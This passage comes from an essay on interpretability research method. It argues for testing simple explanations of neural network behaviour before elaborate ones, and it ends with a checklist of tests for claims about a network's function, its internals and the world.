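| Test the simple account first | The test is cheap, and the simple account has a reasonable chance of being enough |
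| Prefer the simple account when the two are tied | The simple account was already more likely, for reasons specific to the case |

The reporting rule is the easiest to defend because it depends only on the first premise and applies even if the researcher thought of the simple account last. Without the comparison, readers can't tell how much of the evidence supports the elaborate claim. The researcher can still argue for that claim on other grounds.

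Whether to test simple explanations first depends on the effort involved, so the rule has exceptions. It is hard to apply in open-ended exploration, where there may not yet be a claim to test. The case for testing early is stronger because people tend to believe elaborate explanations, and a researcher who has not yet developed one has less to lose if a simple explanation is right.

The rule about ties corresponds to the conservative version of Morgan's canon and has the same problem. If the evidence is neutral, preferring one account requires some other reason. Sometimes there is a good one, such as knowing that almost any language model contains word information. The flexibility of the elaborate account is another. Suppose the simple account predicts one of four possible results, while the elaborate one fits all four equally well. If the predicted result occurs, it had a probability of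 1 under the simple account and ¼ under the elaborate one, so the evidence favours the simple account by four to one even though both fit. Without a reason of this kind, the researcher should leave the question open.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is about which model to use. It requires only that the simpler model predict as well and be easier to check, even if it isn't a truer description of anything.

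### A checklist

For each kind of claim, the steps below go from the least to the most resource-intensive tests. The steps for claims about internals follow Hu and colleagues' distinction between the information a network contains, the information it uses, and the role a component plays. Researchers need only the steps for the claim they are making, but they should always first write down the simplest rival explanation and a result that would count against it.

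| Claim | Step | Result that would justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| About the function | 1. Fit a simple rule to the network's outputs and check it on new cases | The rule disagrees with the network more than a retrained copy does |
| | 2. Test inputs on which the simple and elaborate accounts disagree | The network's outputs follow the elaborate account |
| About internals | 1. Try to read the property from the raw inputs and from a network with random weights | The trained network does better than both by a margin set in advance |
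| | 2. Change the part that supposedly carries the property | The behaviour changes as predicted, and unrelated behaviour does not |
| | 3. Intervene where rival accounts of the part's role predict different effects | The effects fit only the proposed role |
| About the world | 1. Fit a simple baseline to the true labels, using the same data | The network beats the baseline by a margin set in advance |
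| | 2. Test the proposed pattern with new data or an experiment that does not rely on the network | The pattern appears there too |

If a step does not give the result in the last column, the elaborate claim may still be true. The researcher can look for a more sensitive test, as von Frisch did with the bees, but should not publish the claim as established before finding one that supports it. Hu and colleagues also expect researchers to return to earlier steps. An intervention may show that a computation is spread over many units and that the single unit the researchers started with was the wrong thing to study.
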